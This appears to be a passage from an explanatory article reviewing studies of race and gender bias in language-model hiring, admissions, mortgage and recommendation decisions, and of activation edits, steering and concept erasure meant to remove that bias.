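Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint edit on hiring decisions. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

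In simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added realistic context, such as Meta's name, its office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed average race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the passages about diversity from the description made little difference.

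The added context may not have made the models more biased. The same preference for some names could have been present in the simple prompts without changing many decisions, because the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants there and few applicants were close enough to the borderline for a name to change the outcome. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B accepted only 40% and Gemma 3 12B 54%, and these two models had the largest race gaps. The other two still accepted about 80% and had gaps of 2 to 4 points.

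The results for written reasoning fit this explanation. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, they accepted most applicants and the race gap largely disappeared. The gap returned when the researchers also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

In the conditions where the decisions showed a clear gap, the researchers searched this reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found no mention of either in Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender. In one case, Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, calling the skills from a military career transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

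### Editing race and gender out of the decision

Karvonen and Marks took the race and gender directions for the edit from Anthropic's 2023 decision scenarios, not from the résumés. They divided each number in a direction by how much that number usually varies, then normalised the direction. The division reduced the damage to the Gemma 3 models. They then moved the activations to the midpoint at every token and layer.

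The table shows the gaps in acceptance rates with Meta's description, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that Black or female applicants were accepted more often. The last column shows the drop in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | Points lost on MMLU |
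|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every average gap after the edit is below 2.5 points, but some of these averages include gaps in opposite directions that partly cancel out. The edited Gemma 3 12B accepted women 5.4 points more often than men with one instruction, and men 3.2 points more often than women with another. Ignoring direction, its typical gender gap only fell from 2.6 points before the edit to 2.3 after it. Each rate comes from about 220 applications, so some of this variation is probably chance. The reduction in the race gap is much clearer.

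The edit also worked when the only cue was a college. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small both favoured Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, they favoured Georgetown and Emory by 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively. Colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, so the original gap may not be entirely due to race. But a direction learned from descriptions of people closed most of the gap, which suggests that the models represent a Black-sounding name and a historically Black college in partly the same way.

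### What survived the instruction

The anti-bias instruction came before the résumé in every prompt, including those used with the edit, so it could have changed the activations at the name. Yet the gap remained until the researchers edited the activations along the race and gender directions. If the instruction had already removed all differences along these directions, or stopped later layers from responding to them, the edit should have had little effect. A usable representation of race therefore survived the instruction, at least in the models and prompts with clear gaps.

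The instruction may still have weakened this representation. Karvonen and Marks published no results for prompts without an instruction, so the size of the original gap is unknown, and the small gaps in the simple prompts don't prove that the instructions worked there.

An edit can also affect decisions in ways unrelated to race or gender. With Meta's description, the edit raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 54% to 67% and lowered Mistral Small's from 40% to 33%. The study's closest thing to a blind baseline is its set of nameless résumés with a college affiliation, of which the unedited models accepted 54% and 58%, respectively. So although the edit closed the race gap, it moved both models' overall acceptance rates further from this baseline. Instructions had a similar effect in Christian and Mazor's tests.

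This may be partly because an activation halfway between those for women and men need not resemble the one the model would compute for an applicant of unknown gender. A useful control would shift the activation by the same amount along an unrelated direction, to show how much any change of this size affects acceptance.

The four instructions also differ from "do not infer gender or age". They mostly forbid discrimination or certain influences on the decision, though the longest also forbids letting assumptions based on names affect the assessment. Their failure is evidence that a model can still use race and gender despite a prompt, but a different instruction might work better.

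An employer that uses a closed commercial model cannot make these edits and can change only the text it gives the model, for example by using the blind copies described earlier.

### A fairness sentence that increased bias

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) compares prompt instructions with edits to the representation of race in two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models read invented profiles and decided whether to admit a student or hire a worker. Each hiring profile listed a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals.

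The researchers gave each set of qualifications an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. They counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged it over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. The bias score is 0 if the name never changes the decision. It is 43.3 if one name always gets a different decision from the other three, and 50 if the names always split two against two.

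They then added "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" to the end of the prompt.

| Model and task | Bias score, before and after | Acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, hiring | 8.55 → 20.34 | 64% → 44% |
| Gemma 2B, admissions | 13.54 → 19.60 | 55% → 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hiring | 26.79 → 1.79 | 69% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, admissions | 14.20 → 0.87 | 52% → 99% |

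A bias score of 8.55 means the name affected the decision for 17% to 20% of Gemma's hiring profiles. With the sentence, the name affected 41% to 47%. Llama's bias almost vanished, but only because it accepted nearly everyone. Longer versions of the sentence produced similar extremes. When told that it was very important for demographic characteristics not to influence the decision, Gemma rejected every job applicant, so its bias score was zero.

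These models seem to have treated the sentence largely as a cue to be stricter or more lenient. A tester who saw only the bias scores would have thought the sentence worked very well in Llama.

### Averaging the race signal

A single direction may not capture all that a model stores about race, so Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace, which is a set of many directions. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which works by swapping parts of activations:

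1. Run the model on two profiles, such as a strong one from Scott and a weak one from Deandre.
2. In Scott's activation, replace only the part that lies in a candidate subspace with the corresponding part of Deandre's.
3. Check whether the model now makes the decision that it makes for Scott's qualifications under the name Deandre.
4. Adjust the subspace until this happens as often as possible.

The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. Swapping it at the last token produced the intended decision in up to 85% of admissions tests and 84% of hiring tests. For Llama, the best result was about 72%. These results are stronger evidence than a probe score because the researchers chose the subspace for its effect on the decision. But a subspace that takes up about a quarter of the activation could contain more than race.

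Replacing each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over applicants of all races cut Gemma's bias score by 57%, to 5.75, in admissions and by 38%, to 5.31, in hiring. Its acceptance rates rose by only 5 points in admissions and 2 in hiring. Deleting the subspace instead made Gemma reject every job applicant, and so did deleting a random subspace of the same size.

The method was less successful in Llama. In admissions, its bias score fell by about a third, but the model switched from favouring Asian applicants to favouring White ones. In hiring, the score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. Before the edit, Llama hired 83% of Asian and 50% of White applicants. Afterwards, it hired 20% of Asian and 85% of White applicants, so race still affected its decisions.

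The subspace also transferred poorly from sentences to lists. When the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging within Gemma's admissions subspace cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The same subspace did lower the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, and a subspace learned from lists reduced bias in ordinary sentences. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging within the subspace worked about as well as averaging the entire activation.

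Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred much better, from short invented scenarios to real résumés. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in many ways. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction for each attribute at every token, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at the last token of one layer.

Nguyen and Tan appear to have tested their edits without the fairness sentence, so their results show that race was present and usable in the ordinary prompts, but not how the sentence affected it.

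### Pushing a mortgage decision with the race signal

A representation can also have almost no effect on a model's decisions until someone amplifies it. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, Gemma 3 12B made the same decision for the Black and the White name in 1,478 of 1,500 pairs, although the difference between the two groups' activations grew through almost all layers. Of the other 22 pairs, 12 favoured the White name and 10 the Black one. The model's confidence, measured as the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "deny", did not differ reliably between the two groups either.

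The researchers used additive steering to test whether this difference could affect a decision. They took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed the model's activations for them towards the average for Black names. The strongest push in layers 18 to 24 turned almost every approval into a rejection. Pushes in the early and late layers had little effect.

Moving rejected applications with Black names the other way, towards the White average, had much less effect and rarely produced an approval. The researchers conclude that the model suppresses the race signal unevenly. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, steering was most effective at changing decisions for applications with Black names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering mostly made the output incoherent. The direction of the effect in one model is therefore weak evidence of how language models in general treat Black applicants.

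The pushes were also far larger than any difference a name produces, ranging from 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups. At layer 24, the average difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so the strongest push was about 40% of that size. In the two-number example, steering with α at −40 would move Maria's activation from (17, 6) to (−223, −314), far past Mario's at (11, −2).

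The 1,500 pairs show that the race signal has almost no effect at its natural strength. Steering shows only what the signal could do if something amplified it beyond its level in an ordinary application.

The size of the push also matters for the control described earlier, in which Tripathy and Buckmann used two sets of names from the same racial group. The difference between those sets was much smaller than the race difference, so multiplying it by 40 gave a weaker push. They also took the race difference from layer 46, where it is largest, and added it at layer 24. At 10 times its natural size, it reversed all 32 approvals, which they see as evidence that the layer-46 difference carries information relevant to the decision. But activations are also much larger at layer 46, so the push was enormous relative to those at layer 24, and its size could explain part of the effect.

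They also found that a small amount of further training could create a racial gap in decisions, as their adversarial prompts had. Their standard prompt had no fairness instruction, so the study does not show whether one would weaken the signal or protect against these changes.

### Less gender inside, more difference in the answers

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the gender direction made models' recommendations for women and men less alike. If the direction caused most of the difference, removing it should have made them more alike. Each prompt listed films or books that a user had liked, stated that the user was a woman or a man, and asked for ten more. The researchers compared the lists for women and men on a scale where 0 means identical and higher numbers mean less overlap. Differences near the top of the lists count more.

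They calculated the average difference between the activations for women and men and chose the five layers where it was strongest. While the model read the prompt, they removed the component of the activations along that difference at those layers. The internal difference in the table is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two activations, combined over four layers.

| Model and items | Internal difference, before and after | Difference between lists, before and after |
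|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

In all three cases, the activations became more alike, but the recommendations became less alike. A tester who measured only the activations would have thought the edit worked.

The edit may have damaged the models' ability to make recommendations. It set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint between women and men. If both groups normally sit far from zero, this also deletes something they share. Karvonen and Marks found in early tests that a similar deletion left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint.

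The edit was also incomplete because it covered only five layers and left the word "woman" or "man" in the prompt. Other parts of the activations could still encode the user's gender, and the remaining layers could use that information.

A list of ten titles is also easier to disrupt than a yes-or-no decision, because each title influences the next and a tiny change in the first can alter the rest. An edited model might produce very different lists after any small change to the prompt, even one unrelated to gender. Replacing a neutral word in the prompt and measuring how much the list changes, both before and after editing the model, would show how much of the difference comes from general instability.

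The experiment therefore leaves open whether the gender direction affected the recommendations, but it shows that reducing a difference in the activations does not necessarily reduce the difference in the answers. An instruction that makes Maria's and Mario's activations more alike may likewise leave the gap between their scores unchanged, so a tester has to measure the scores as well.

### Gender that a linear edit cannot remove

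Even an edit that does no damage can leave gender in a form that a linear probe misses. In another invented example, the first number in an activation is +1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer. The second is +1 if the applicant's gender is the more common one in that job, and −1 otherwise. There are equal numbers of applicants for each combination of job and gender.

| Applicant | First number | Second number | Product |
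|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Woman, engineer | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Man, nurse | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Man, engineer | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both women and men, so there is no difference between the averages to edit. A linear probe trained as described earlier would end up with weights of zero and assign every applicant a 50% probability of being a woman. But the product of the two numbers always identifies the applicant's gender. The feed-forward part of a layer is nonlinear and can compute something close to a product, so gender could still affect the score.

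Linear erasure makes the two group averages identical, so a linear probe has nothing to learn. The simple midpoint edit does this exactly at the layer where it acts, if u points along the difference between the averages. Karvonen and Marks's version rescales the direction first, so u generally points slightly away from that difference. This can leave a small gap between the averages that a newly trained linear probe might find. Neither version removes information like the product in the table.

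Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, developed a method for removing nonlinear traces as well. They train one small network to turn an activation into a new list of numbers, and a second to reconstruct the original activation from that list and the person's gender. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the new list and gender

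The second network receives the gender separately, so the new list does not need to contain it. The penalty, with strength λ, pushes gender out of the list, and the reconstruction error discourages the first network from discarding anything else. The penalty covers nonlinear dependence, including the product in the example.

The researchers proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new list is completely independent of gender, no probe of any kind can recover gender from it. The list also keeps as much other information about the activation as any gender-free version could. Training only approximates these conditions, so they also tested the method with newly trained probes.

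The experiments used short biographies of people in 28 professions. With activations from BERT, an older Google language model, the method reduced accuracy in predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. With the best competing method, profession accuracy was 61% at a similar level of gender accuracy. With Llama-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%.

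In these erasure tests, the researchers took one list of activations from the model for each biography and gave it to separate classifiers. They did not test whether a model using the altered activations would make fairer hiring decisions. When processing later tokens, such a model could also get the applicant's name again from positions that the method had not changed.

The proof also assumes that all the information worth keeping is independent of gender. Profession is not, because most nurses are women and most engineers are men. Removing all information about gender would therefore also remove some information about profession.

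Age would make this conflict worse. None of these studies edited an age direction in hiring decisions. A midpoint between the averages for younger and older applicants might make everyone look middle-aged to the model rather than leave their age unknown. Years of experience also reveal a lot about age, so removing everything a probe could use to guess that Maria is in her late fifties would also remove much of the information about her career.
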